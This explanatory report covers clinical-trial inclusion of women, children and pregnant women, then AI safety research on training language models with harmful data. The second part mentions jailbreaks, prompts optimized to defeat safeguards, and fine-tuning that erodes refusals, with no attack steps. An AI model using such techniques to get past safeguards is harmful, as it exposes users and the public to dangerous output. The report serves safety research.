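The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 requires researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, to include women and minority groups in clinical studies. They cannot leave these groups out because of cost. In large late-stage trials, researchers must also plan a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects these groups differently. The act does not apply to trials that drug companies pay for themselves.

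Women now enroll in clinical research in large numbers. In 2015, the US Government Accountability Office found that more women than men had joined NIH-funded clinical research in every year from 2005 to 2014. The European Medicines Agency considers the share of women in the trials behind new medicines usually appropriate. The act is not the only reason for the change, since the FDA dropped its own restrictions on women in early trials the same year the act passed.

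Analysis of results by sex and by race or ethnicity has lagged behind enrollment. *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (Geller, Koch and colleagues, 2018) examined 142 NIH-funded randomized trials published in 2015. In the 107 trials that enrolled both sexes, the median share of women was 46%, but only 26% of those trials reported any outcome by sex or included sex in the analysis. Of all 142 trials, 13% reported or analyzed outcomes by race or ethnicity. The team found no significant improvement on its earlier reviews, which covered 2004 and 2009.

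Even a trial that does report results by sex may be too small to show a difference. Suppose half the participants are women. An estimate of the treatment's effect based on women alone has about twice the variance of the estimate based on everyone, and so does an estimate based on men alone. The variance of the difference between them is the sum of the two:

2V + 2V = 4V

The trial would therefore need about four times as many participants to detect a difference between the sexes as large as the treatment's overall effect, and about 16 times as many to detect a difference half that size. NIH accepts an analysis as valid even if it has little statistical power, so a trial can comply with the act and still miss a substantial difference.

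Congress extended the enrollment approach to companies in 2022 through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which requires diversity action plans for certain late-stage trials (RAPS, *FDA issues diversity action plan draft guidance*). In them, companies set enrollment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age, and describe how they intend to meet those goals. According to Clinical Trials Arena, the requirement covers only trials that start enrolling at least 180 days after the FDA publishes its final guidance.

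The FDA published draft guidance on diversity in clinical trials in June 2024 but took it off its website after President Trump's executive order on diversity programs in January 2025. AJMC's *FDA quietly removes draft guidance on diversity in clinical trials* gives the legal deadline for the final version as June 26, 2025. The FDA missed that deadline. DecenTrialz's *FDA Diversity Action Plan in 2026*, an August 2026 article by a company that sells trial services, reports that the guidance returned under a court order and that companies had voluntarily submitted hundreds of diversity plans.

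In December 2025, the FDA finalized different guidance, on enhancing participation in trials. *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Clinical Trial Participation* (Miller and Yang, 2026) traces it to an earlier draft. According to DecenTrialz, it has effectively replaced the guidance on diversity plans. The 2022 law remains in place, but by late August 2026 the event that would make its plans compulsory had not happened. So far the law has produced mostly paperwork. Even if it takes full effect, companies will have to set enrollment goals, which by themselves won't show whether a drug works differently in the people they enroll.

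### Rewarding and requiring studies in children

Congress took a different approach with children, by asking for studies of the drugs themselves. In 1997 it created a reward for companies that do these studies, and it renewed the reward in the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002. The FDA sends a company a written request for particular studies, and if the company carries them out, it gets six more months of protection from generic competition. The extension covers all the company's products with the same active ingredient, including those only adults use. The company gets it whatever the studies find, so it has no financial reason to avoid a study that might show the drug doesn't work in children.

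The reward is often much larger than the cost of the trials. Jennifer Li of Duke University and her colleagues studied nine drugs in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (2007). The median cost of the requested trials was about $12 million, and the median net benefit to the company was about $134 million. One company lost about $9 million. Patients and insurers pay for the reward because cheaper generics arrive later. The reward also works best for drugs that already sell well to adults, which may not be the drugs children need most.

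The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 requires companies that seek approval for a new active ingredient, use, dosing schedule, form or route of administration to study the product in children as well, unless the FDA waives or postpones the requirement. Waivers make sense for conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, which children don't get. The act also exempts many drugs for rare diseases, which leaves a large gap because many serious childhood diseases are rare. A 2017 law narrowed this gap for cancer drugs whose molecular targets matter in childhood cancers.

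These programs have led to new information about children on more than 1,000 drug labels. *Impact of Pediatric Exclusivity on Drug Labeling and Demonstrations of Efficacy* (Wharton, Murphy and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 189 drugs whose makers had earned the extra six months between 1998 and 2012. Of these, 173 (92%) gained new information about children on their labels, and 108 (57%) gained approval for a new use or age group. For 78 drugs (about 42%), the studies did not establish that the drug worked in children.

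The negative results in that last group may be the most valuable. Doctors can legally prescribe most adult drugs to children, and without these studies they would have had to assume that the drugs worked. But a negative result can come from a badly designed trial or the wrong dose, so it doesn't prove that a drug is useless.

Requiring companies to study their drugs in children has produced evidence, but doctors treated children without it for years. *Completion Rate and Reporting of Mandatory Pediatric Postmarketing Studies* (Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues, 2019) covers 114 new drugs and new uses that the FDA approved from 2007 to 2014 on condition that companies later study them in children. By the end of 2017, companies had completed only 75 of the 222 required studies (34%). The share of labels with any information about children rose from 16% at approval to 41% after a median of 6.8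 years.

Newborns gained least from these laws. In *Drug Labeling and Exposure in Neonates*, Laughon, Avant and colleagues (2014) identified 28 drugs that companies had studied in newborns under the laws, then checked the records of 446,335 babies in American hospitals. Doctors had not given 13 of the drugs to any of these babies in their first four weeks, and had given another eight to fewer than 60. Companies had met the requests, but largely for drugs that newborns rarely receive.

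### Extrapolating from adults to children

Companies rarely repeat every adult trial in children. If a disease and its response to treatment are similar enough in adults and children, the FDA can accept adult evidence that the drug works and ask only for studies of dose and safety, or for one smaller trial. *Extrapolation of Adult Data and Other Data in Pediatric Drug-Development Programs* (Dunne, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2011) found that the FDA had extrapolated from existing evidence in this way, at least to some degree, for 82.5% of 166 products. About 61% of the products for which it extrapolated gained a new use in children, compared with 34% of those for which it did not.

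To choose a dose, researchers start from clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of a drug in a given time. A patient with half the clearance needs half the daily dose to keep the same average level in the blood. Smaller bodies clear less, but clearance usually falls more slowly than weight. A common rule scales it with weight to the power 0.75. For a child of 20 kg and an adult of 70 kg:

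Weight alone: 20 / 70 ≈ 0.29

Clearance: (20 / 70)^0.75 ≈ 0.39

If the adult dose is 100 mg, the child needs about 39 mg. Scaling by weight alone would give 29 mg, about a quarter too little. Similarly, trials of the epilepsy drug gabapentin in children led to a recommended daily dose of 40 mg per kilogram at ages three and four, compared with 25 to 35 mg per kilogram from age five.

The rule fails in newborns, whose organs are immature as well as small. For *Human Renal Function Maturation* (2009), Rhodin, Anderson and colleagues combined kidney measurements from 923 people, from premature babies to young adults. After adjusting for body size, they estimated how much of its adult filtering capacity a kidney has at t weeks after the mother's last period:

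Maturity = t^3.4 / (47.7^3.4 + t^3.4)

A full-term baby is born at about 40 weeks, which gives a maturity of 0.35. The table applies this to a drug that leaves the body only through kidney filtration.

| Patient | Scaled by weight | Scaled by weight^0.75 | Also adjusted for kidney maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 70 kg | 100 mg | 100 mg | 100 mg |
| Child, 20 kg | 29 mg | 39 mg | 39 mg |
| Newborn, 3.5 kg | 5 mg | 11 mg | 4 mg |

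The rule that improved the child's dose gives the newborn nearly three times too much. Researchers can make the adjustment in the last column only because they have measurements of kidney function in babies. Drugs that the liver breaks down need different adjustments, because each liver enzyme matures at its own pace. Doctors lacked this kind of information when they gave chloramphenicol to premature babies in the 1950s.

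The rule also fails in pregnancy. If a woman's weight rises from 60 to 72 kg, the formula predicts about 15% more clearance, but her clearance of lamotrigine, another epilepsy drug, can roughly double. A dose that controlled her seizures before pregnancy may then stop working.

Knowing the correct dose for children is not enough if their disease or their response to the drug differs from adults'. In the early 2000s, the FDA combined the results of 24 trials of antidepressants in children and adolescents, several of which companies had run to earn the six-month reward. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo, though none died by suicide. The agency required its strongest warning in 2004. Later analyses found no such increase in adults over 24, so even very large trials in that age group would not have revealed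 the danger.

### Admitting pregnant women in stages

Pregnant women have no equivalent of the children's laws in the United States. The most ambitious attempt to include them in clinical trials is E21, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. ICH members endorsed a draft for public comment on May 14, 2025, and the FDA published it as *E21 Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials*.

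Under the draft, companies should consider including pregnant and breastfeeding women in trials of any product that women of childbearing age are likely to use. They should start planning early in development, and either plan to collect data on pregnancy or explain why not. This reverses the usual practice, in which companies that exclude pregnant women often give no reason.

The draft sets no single test for entry. Instead, the company weighs several kinds of evidence together:

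- the condition and who has it
- animal and other laboratory data
- the prospect of benefit
- how the body handles the drug
- whether harm to the pregnancy is biologically plausible
- when in pregnancy women would take it
- how much is known about similar drugs

An older ICH guideline on animal testing, M3(R2), is more definite. It calls for a full set of studies on female reproduction, a standard set of tests for genetic damage, and a review of earlier human safety data before any pregnant woman joins a trial.

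A company developing an asthma drug might finish this work while testing the drug in other adults. It could then enroll a few women late in pregnancy, after the baby's organs have formed, to check the dose. If the results were reassuring, it could open a larger trial to women earlier in pregnancy. The safest order depends on the drug. For anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, the draft's own example, researchers might avoid the last trimester.

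The draft identifies cases where the need for data is especially high, including public health emergencies, diseases such as HIV and lupus that can harm mother or child if untreated, and conditions whose existing treatments are unsatisfactory or risky in pregnancy. In these cases, the draft calls for companies to aim for early data unless they can justify a delay.

E21 also covers women who become pregnant during a trial. Researchers now often take them off the treatment, though the drug may already have reached the embryo. If more women could stay on treatment, trials would collect data on the first weeks of pregnancy, the period that the false alarm over dolutegravir concerned.

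#### Where the guideline stands

ICH had not adopted E21 by its June 2026 assembly. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* names an annex on good clinical practice as the finalised guideline adopted there, and Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, lists E21 among the guidelines still in progress. EMA's *Women's health* page, updated on November 16, still referred to the guideline's development. ICH's next assembly was due to begin the following day, but *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21* gives early 2028 as the expected date for the final text.

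The European and American agencies had published the guidelines only as a draft when *Including pregnant and breastfeeding women in clinical trials*, an article from the publisher BMJ Group, described them as "recently adopted".

It is therefore too early to judge whether E21 works, but there are reasons to doubt that it will. FDA guidance does not bind companies, and E21 offers them no reward comparable to the six-month one. Regulators will also apply E21 alongside existing law. Hogan Lovells' *Trial diversity in the EU* describes European safeguards under which a trial should offer the woman or her child a possible direct benefit that outweighs the risks and burdens. European law allows trials without such a benefit only if they carry minimal risk and the same knowledge could not be gained by studying other women.

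Enrollment of pregnant women in trials had not visibly changed by late 2026. MHRA (2026), the UK medicines regulator, said when it launched a women's health program in November that under 1% of British trials include pregnant women. *A decade of clinical trials in Italy (2016–2025)* found that inclusion of pregnant and breastfeeding women peaked unusually in 2020, when the pandemic made evidence urgent, but described it overall as "episodic and reactive". The peak suggests that researchers can include more pregnant women when they have a strong enough reason.

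### Watching what happens after approval

Trials rarely include pregnant women, so most evidence about a drug's effects in pregnancy comes from women who take it after it goes on sale. Women who have taken the drug can join a pregnancy registry. They enroll before anyone knows how the pregnancy will end, because a woman whose baby has a birth defect may be more likely to report what she took. Researchers then compare the enrolled women's babies with those of women who took a different drug or none.

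Registries have produced some of the most useful evidence on drugs in pregnancy. *Comparative Safety of Antiepileptic Drugs During Pregnancy* (Hernández-Díaz, Smith and colleagues, 2012) used a North American registry to count major malformations among babies whose mothers took only one epilepsy drug early in pregnancy.

| Drug taken in the first trimester | Babies with major malformations | Share |
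|---|---|---|
| Valproate | 30 of 323 | 9.3% |
| Lamotrigine | 31 of 1,562 | 2.0% |
| None | 5 of 442 | 1.1% |

Many women with epilepsy can't safely go without treatment, so a comparison between drugs is more useful to them than a general warning. But valproate had been on sale in the United States since 1978, and doctors had suspected since the early 1980s that it caused birth defects. Many women took it before a registry could measure the risk this clearly.

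Such delays are normal. *Evolving Knowledge of the Teratogenicity of Medications in Human Pregnancy* (Adam, Polifka and Friedman, 2011) reviewed 172 drugs that the FDA approved from 2000 to 2010. Experts could not determine the risk of birth defects for 168 of them (98%). Drugs approved in the previous two decades whose risk was at first undetermined took an average of 27 years to receive a more precise rating.

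Health records cover many more pregnancies than registries do, but women who take a drug often differ in other ways from those who don't. In *Antidepressant Use in Pregnancy and the Risk of Cardiac Defects* (2014), Huybrechts, Palmsten and colleagues studied about 950,000 pregnancies in American insurance records. Heart defects were 25% more common among babies whose mothers took SSRIs, the most widely used type of antidepressant. Most of that increase came from other differences between the women. It fell to 12% when the researchers compared only women with depression, and to 6% after they adjusted for other differences, with a confidence interval from 7% lower to 22% higher.

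Jardine and de Bruijn (2026) argue in *Towards improving the safety of medication use in pregnancy* that observational studies like these may be the fastest and most effective way to close the gap, because including pregnant women in trials is complicated. They also call for guidelines to make the studies more useful. Regulators have moved slowly here too. When *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* compared the official guidance, the main American document and one of the European ones were both drafts from 2019.

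Observational studies have clearly changed the evidence on drugs in pregnancy, as valproate shows. But the first pregnant women to take a drug do so without that evidence, and with less monitoring than they would get in a trial. If doctors avoid prescribing the drug in pregnancy, no data accumulate, and women who would have benefited continue to go without it.

### Reweighting trial results

Sometimes a trial does include a group, but in the wrong proportion. Researchers can then give each participant a weight so that the trial resembles the patients they care about, much as OpenAI did with its filtered images. For a group g:

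Weight = share of g in the target population / share of g in the trial

In *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, Cole and Stuart (2010) applied this idea to a trial of 1,156 Americans with HIV. In the trial, adding a third drug to two others roughly halved the rate of AIDS or death (hazard ratio 0.51). Cole and Stuart weighted the participants by age, sex and race to resemble people infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. This made the estimated benefit slightly smaller (hazard ratio 0.57) and widened the 95% confidence interval from 0.33–0.77 to 0.33–1.00.

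Reweighting requires two conditions. The first is that the researchers have measured whatever makes patients respond differently. If kidney function matters and they weight only by age, the answer can be wrong. The second is overlap, which here means that every kind of patient in the target population had some chance of being in the trial:

P(in the trial | patient characteristics) > 0

Suppose a trial enrolls 1,000 people, none of them 80 or older, and a clinic wants to know how well the treatment would work for its patients.

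| Age | People in trial | Share of trial | Share of clinic's patients | Weight | Deaths prevented per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 800 | 80% | 30% | 0.375 | 6 |
| 65 to 79 | 200 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 80 and over | 0 | 0% | 30% | 30/0 (undefined) | Unknown |

The trial's average result is 5.2 deaths prevented per 100 people treated (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2). Reweighting this result by age works for the clinic's patients under 80. Of these patients, 43% are under 65 and 57% are 65 to 79, so the expected benefit is about 3.7 deaths prevented per 100 treated.

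That estimate is less precise than the trial's own, because 200 people now count for more than the other 800. A standard formula divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

700² / 912.5 ≈ 537

The reweighted trial is about as informative as one with 537 equally weighted people. If only 20 people had been aged 65 to 79, each would have needed a far larger weight, and the estimate would have been much noisier.

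For the clinic as a whole, no weight can help, because there is nobody aged 80 or older to count more heavily. If the unknown effect in that group is E, the clinic's average is:

0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × E = 2.6 + 0.3E

| True effect in people 80 and over | Average effect across the clinic |
|---|---|
| 2 deaths prevented per 100 | 3.2 prevented |
| No effect | 2.6 prevented |
| 10 extra deaths per 100 | 0.4 extra deaths |

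The trial would have produced the same data in all three cases. A larger trial with the same age limit wouldn't distinguish them either, but it would measure the effects in younger patients more precisely.

A statistical model could still produce an answer by extrapolating. The benefit falls by four deaths between the first two age groups, so a straight line would predict two extra deaths per 100 people aged 80 or older. But that prediction assumes the line continues, and no data from the trial could confirm that it does.

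The same limit applied to spironolactone. Reweighting the RALES participants could not have shown how often the drug would harm the patients with weak kidneys whom the trial had excluded. Researchers needed data from such patients who had taken it.

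## Can a model learn about harmful material without learning to produce it?

A model can, to some extent, learn about harmful material without learning to produce it. Some methods make the model less likely to write such material, and others store the knowledge where the developer can control who uses it. But most of the experiments measured only harmful output, or how well a model predicts text on a removed subject. Few tested whether the model could still recognize harmful material.

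| Method | What happens to the harmful text | Was recognition tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Another AI model turns it into explanations and refusals | Only with linear probes |
| Labeling | It stays in the training data, marked as harmful | Yes, with a small improvement |
| Reading without predicting | It stays, but the model isn't trained to write it | Yes, for toxicity and medicine |
| Separate recognizer | A small classifier trains on it instead | Yes, since recognition is the classifier's job |
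| Divided access | It goes to a second model or a database for approved users | No |
| Removable parameters | It trains a part of the model that the developer can delete | No, only prediction error |

### Rewriting harmful text

*Safety Pretraining* tests the idea that a model should meet harmful subjects in a responsible setting, much as children learn about them in school. Maini and colleagues scored web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. They then used an AI model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 as lectures, podcasts, conversations and other formats, with explanations of what is wrong or risky. One original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with almost no comment. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that it comes from a painful and racist part of the country's history.

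The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons. They also turned these refusals into articles about ethics, so that the lessons wouldn't be limited to conversations.

They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this data, then gave them all the same safety training. After the safety training, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

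| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages that scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than no filtering. According to the paper, this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The paper credits the articles about ethics with the largest gain, but its figures show a bigger drop from the rewritten pages (10.2 points) and the refusals (8.5 points) than from the articles (5.1 points).

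*Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered model was also considerably easier to manipulate with examples in a prompt than the unfiltered one, and only slightly harder to retrain for harmful purposes. This supports the finding that filtering for general harmfulness can backfire, though both teams tested the same small model.

It is less clear that a blind spot caused the failure. The comparison measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, and a model can comply with a request that it recognizes as harmful. Keeping only pages that scored 0 also removes a lot of mildly sensitive text, so the training data may have lost variety as well as harmful material.

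A model trained on rewritten material probably learns the facts better than it learns to recognize the original kind of writing. From the conversation about Duluth, it learns that the lynchings happened and that they were wrong. It doesn't see how the people who bought such postcards wrote about them, and a moderator's tool would need to recognize that kind of writing. The refusals fill part of this gap because they include the user's harmful requests. But an AI model wrote those requests too, and they may be easier to recognize than real ones.

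The approach also takes a lot of computing, since the rewritten collection contains more than 100 billion tokens. It did not reduce general abilities. The paper is inconsistent about excessive refusals. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness, while its test on 300 harmless but controversial-sounding requests found no such loss.

### Labeling it

Labeling leaves harmful text unchanged but marks it, so that a model learns both the text and that it is unwanted. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) called this conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They used an automatic rater to score each sentence or line of the training documents, then placed a tag meaning "good" or "bad" before it based on the score. The model learned what kind of text follows each tag, so they started its output with the "good" tag to get acceptable text.

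*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, reports that in the tests on toxicity and personal data, the researchers also stopped the model from writing either tag itself, so it couldn't switch to "bad" partway through. Of the five training methods that Korbak and colleagues compared, conditional training best balanced avoiding unwanted text with keeping general ability. Giving the model feedback during pretraining also worked much better than letting it learn bad habits and then fine-tuning them away.

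Prabhumoye and colleagues used ordinary sentences as labels, such as a notice that a non-toxic post follows. They labeled 90% of the passages that Perspective scored at 0.5 or above, and 90% of those it scored below 0.1. They left the rest unlabeled so that the model would also learn to work without labels.

With a non-toxic label in front of each prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell by 61%, compared with 17% for filtering. Without the label, it fell by 7%. The method therefore depends heavily on who controls the prompt. A company can add the label to every conversation on its own website, but someone running an open-weight model can leave it out or use the label for toxic text.

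This is one of the few experiments on alternatives to filtering that also tested recognition. Filtering did not improve the classification of offensive posts, while training with these labels improved it slightly, by about 1.3% over the model trained on the same kind of data without them.

A labeled model could also work as a classifier in a more direct way, by comparing how well it predicts a text after each label:

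P(toxic | text) / P(non-toxic | text) = [P(text | toxic label) / P(text | non-toxic label)] × [P(toxic) / P(non-toxic)]

Suppose a post is 20 tokens long, and the model's average loss per token is 2.0 after the toxic label and 2.3 after the non-toxic one. The toxic label then makes the post e^(20 × 0.3) ≈ 403 times as probable as the non-toxic label does. If 4% of posts are toxic, the odds that this one is toxic are 403 × 4/96 ≈ 17 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. Training a model to write toxic text on request would thus also let it recognize such text. Prabhumoye and colleagues didn't use this calculation in their test.

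*Safety Pretraining* inserted a warning tag at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of their length, and never in safe ones. The model learned to predict the tag whenever a text turned harmful. While the model writes, a search procedure compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and picks the most probable of the rest. Adding the tags and this search to the paper's other measures cut the success rate of harmful requests from 20.0% to 8.4%. Introducing the tags only in fine-tuning gave a success rate of about 30%.

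The usual objection to labeling is that the model still learns the harmful knowledge. Chen and colleagues preferred filtering because users might extract that knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The objection is much stronger for weapons than for insults. Almost any language model can compose an insult, so filtering insults instead of labeling them would prevent little harm, but a single successful jailbreak could give a user a working laboratory method for making a weapon.

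### When to introduce the material

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* examines whether a model should learn about safe subjects first. Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, starting with safe text only. They introduced the rewritten pages and refusals at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. They ran the experiment with and without warning tags.

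The best starting point depended on whether the team used the tags to steer the model's output:

| When harmful requests were tested | Best start with ordinary output | Best start with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | After 20% to 60% | From the beginning |
| After safety training | After 20% to 60% | From the beginning |
| After further training on mathematics | After about 20% | From the beginning |
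| With text optimized to defeat the model's safeguards | Little difference | After 20% to 60% |

Immediately after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe with ordinary output. All the other models in the comparison received the safety material, so the experiment shows that adding rewritten material and refusals is better than filtering alone. It doesn't show that filtering is worse than doing nothing, because none of the models trained on ordinary unfiltered data.

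Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and general facts before it can make good use of lessons about harm. Steering depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, which may take all of training to build. They did not test either explanation. Starting later also reduces the total amount of safety material, but more material did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

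The test of general abilities contains a possible sign of lost knowledge:

| Safety material introduced | Average of seven tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| After 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| After 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The averages are close, and most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The model that received the rewritten pages throughout training answered about twice as many of these questions correctly as the model trained only on safe text. Filtering may have removed facts that rewriting kept. But the rewritten pages may just be dense with facts, and the model that received them after 60% of training did no better than the one that never received them.

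Earlier introduction slightly reduced refusals of ordinary requests when the team used no steering. With steering, it slightly increased them, although the answers the model did give were more helpful.

The closest thing to a recognition test was a set of linear probes that separated safe web pages from harmful ones. The probes worked better the earlier the safety material appeared in training, especially when it included warning tags. This suggests that the tags improve recognition as well as behavior. But the evidence is weaker than it appears, because the probes had to predict the same kind of harm score that the developers had used to place the tags.

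Developers often take a simpler approach. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection filtered the pretraining data and left lessons about safety to post-training. It trained one copy of the pretrained model on the principles the model should follow and another on general skills, then used both as teachers for the final model.

### Reading without predicting

Loss masking keeps unwanted words in a model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. This was one of the methods Rathi and Radford used to remove medical knowledge from models.

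Wang and colleagues, who ran the experiment with Reddit posts, developed this approach for toxic text. Their model had to predict the harmless words that came after a toxic sentence. A model can predict a reply such as "that was a cruel thing to write" more easily if it has understood the sentence before it. With this method, the model got better at recognizing toxicity without its own writing becoming more toxic, so this result comes closest to directly answering yes to this section's question.

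Loss masking seems to work less well for factual knowledge. Rathi and Radford's model trained this way could recognize health questions but knew too little medicine to answer them. Recognizing the topic may be enough for a moderator's tool, but a vaccine researcher would need a model that knows the facts.

### Using a separate recognizer

Developers can use one model to answer users and a separate classifier to recognize harmful material. If the classifier outputs only a score, they can train it on any amount of abuse or weapons research without making it able to write such material. They can then use it to check users' messages and the main model's answers.

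Developers who filter thoroughly have already built such a recognizer, because they needed one to find the material. For *Deep Ignorance*, the team trained its classifier on about 198,000 documents, some labeled by experts. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model.

Chen and colleagues compared several methods, including a "canary model" trained on harmful documents. If the canary predicted a text much better than an ordinary model did, the text probably resembled those documents. This works like the comparison between toxic and non-toxic labels, but uses two models. Unlike a classifier, a canary can write harmful text, so the developer has to restrict access to it. The harmful documents also need protecting. The *Deep Ignorance* team published its models but withheld the documents it had filtered out.

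A classifier that works for filtering training data may be too imprecise for screening conversations. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has a precision of only 44% when set to catch 98% of the unwanted documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. That may be acceptable when a developer has plenty of other documents, but a user would notice if a harmless question were blocked.

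Precision also falls when harmful cases are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 98% of dangerous requests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 requests, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and, on average, about one dangerous one, so only about 1% of flagged requests would be dangerous.

A separate recognizer also leaves the main model's blind spot in place. It can stop a conversation about a dangerous virus without giving the main model the knowledge to explain to a safety officer why a particular experiment is risky. It offers little protection for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the recognizer.

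Companies that run their own models can combine several of these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company currently trains models to refuse and uses classifiers to screen inputs and outputs, but a determined attacker may still reach the underlying knowledge.

### Giving different users different models

Kyle O'Brien proposes two copies of a model for dual-use subjects. More than 99% of users would get the filtered copy, and only registered specialists could use the second, which would also train on the removed documents.

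The proposal works well if the legitimate users are a few scientists whom a company can check and the danger comes mainly from the general public. It works less well for hacking, where the defenders include hobbyists, students and people who maintain free software in their spare time. Checking them all would be difficult, and those who couldn't prove their purpose would be left with the weaker model.

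The specialist copy may also remain worse than a model that was trained on the documents from the start. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding knowledge after pretraining can be less effective than including it during pretraining. It is unclear how much this matters, since retraining closed the gap for the protein models but not for the *Deep Ignorance* models.

A database of the removed documents, open only to approved users, would be cheaper than a second model, but the filtered model would still lack the background knowledge needed to understand them. The developer would also have to prevent copying, because a leaked collection of dangerous papers, already sorted by subject, might be more useful to an attacker than the model.

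The number of filtered models needed grows quickly with the number of sensitive subjects, because different users need different subjects. A virologist may need a model that knows virology but not hacking, while a security company may need the reverse. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a separate filtered model for each kind of user would be far too expensive for the largest models.

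### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Gradient routing is meant to produce all these versions from a single training run. Training a neural network involves making small changes to its parameters after each batch of examples, and the gradient gives the size and direction of each change. Normally, any example can change any parameter. With gradient routing, the developer sets some of these changes to zero depending on what the example is about, so that virology texts mainly change a small group of parameters set aside for virology. After training, the developer can delete that group or leave it in place.

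*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model so that, wherever it had to predict the word "California", that word could affect only one chosen dimension of the model's internal activations. Afterward, that dimension was also closely associated with Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed any of those words.

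They call this effect absorption. Once part of the network is useful for some examples of a subject, it also helps with similar ones, so the rest of the network learns less from them. This could solve a serious problem with filtering, which is that the whole model learns from any harmful document the filter misses. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from such a document may still end up in the removable part.

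#### Does absorption work?

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the unwanted subject and deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it:

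965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

The share that leaked into the rest of the network was smaller in larger models, though even the largest model was tiny. With filtering, that share is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

The same team then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. It set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. The model treated three kinds of articles differently:

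| Article | What the model uses to read it | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | Everything | Only the biology part |
| Confidently labeled as something else | Everything except the biology part | Everything except the biology part |
| Unlabeled | Everything | Everything |

The method in the second row prepares the model to work without its biology part. At any given level of general ability, it removed more biology than filtering did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighboring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment than a strict filter that removed them all. But the model learned more slowly, as if about 5% or 6% of the computing power had been wasted.

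The removal was also hard to reverse. Retraining the model to predict biology as well as an unfiltered one took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as with the strict filter. With RMU, which removes knowledge after pretraining, it took only 13 million.

#### Several subjects at once

Roland and colleagues added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a harmless stand-in for specialized code. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. In a model with 800 million parameters, removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. Filtering took five times as much computing power because each of the five versions compared needed its own training run.

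In this experiment, the separation was less strict than the basic idea suggests, because the shared part of the model also learned from about half of the batches on the four subjects. Blocking it from learning from any of those batches would have separated the knowledge better but made the model worse at the subjects a user was allowed to access.

The removable modules' advantage over filtering appeared when labels were missing. When the team labeled only half the training data, the filtered model still predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model would with 85% of its training. For the removable modules, the figure was 60%. Neither method removed the subjects completely, but the modules came considerably closer.

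Small add-ons called LoRA adapters are a simpler alternative. The developer trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and trains one adapter for each subject. The adapters performed as well as the modules when the data were fully labeled and only one adapter was in use. Their performance generally fell when several were active together, which would be a problem for a scientist whose work spans virology and nuclear physics.

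Roland and colleagues repeated the main comparison at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The modules' results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and with both methods the loss on removed subjects grew with model size. The protein models showed the same pattern with viruses. This is encouraging for safety, but it also means users of the reduced version would miss out on more as models improve.

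#### What removable parts can't do

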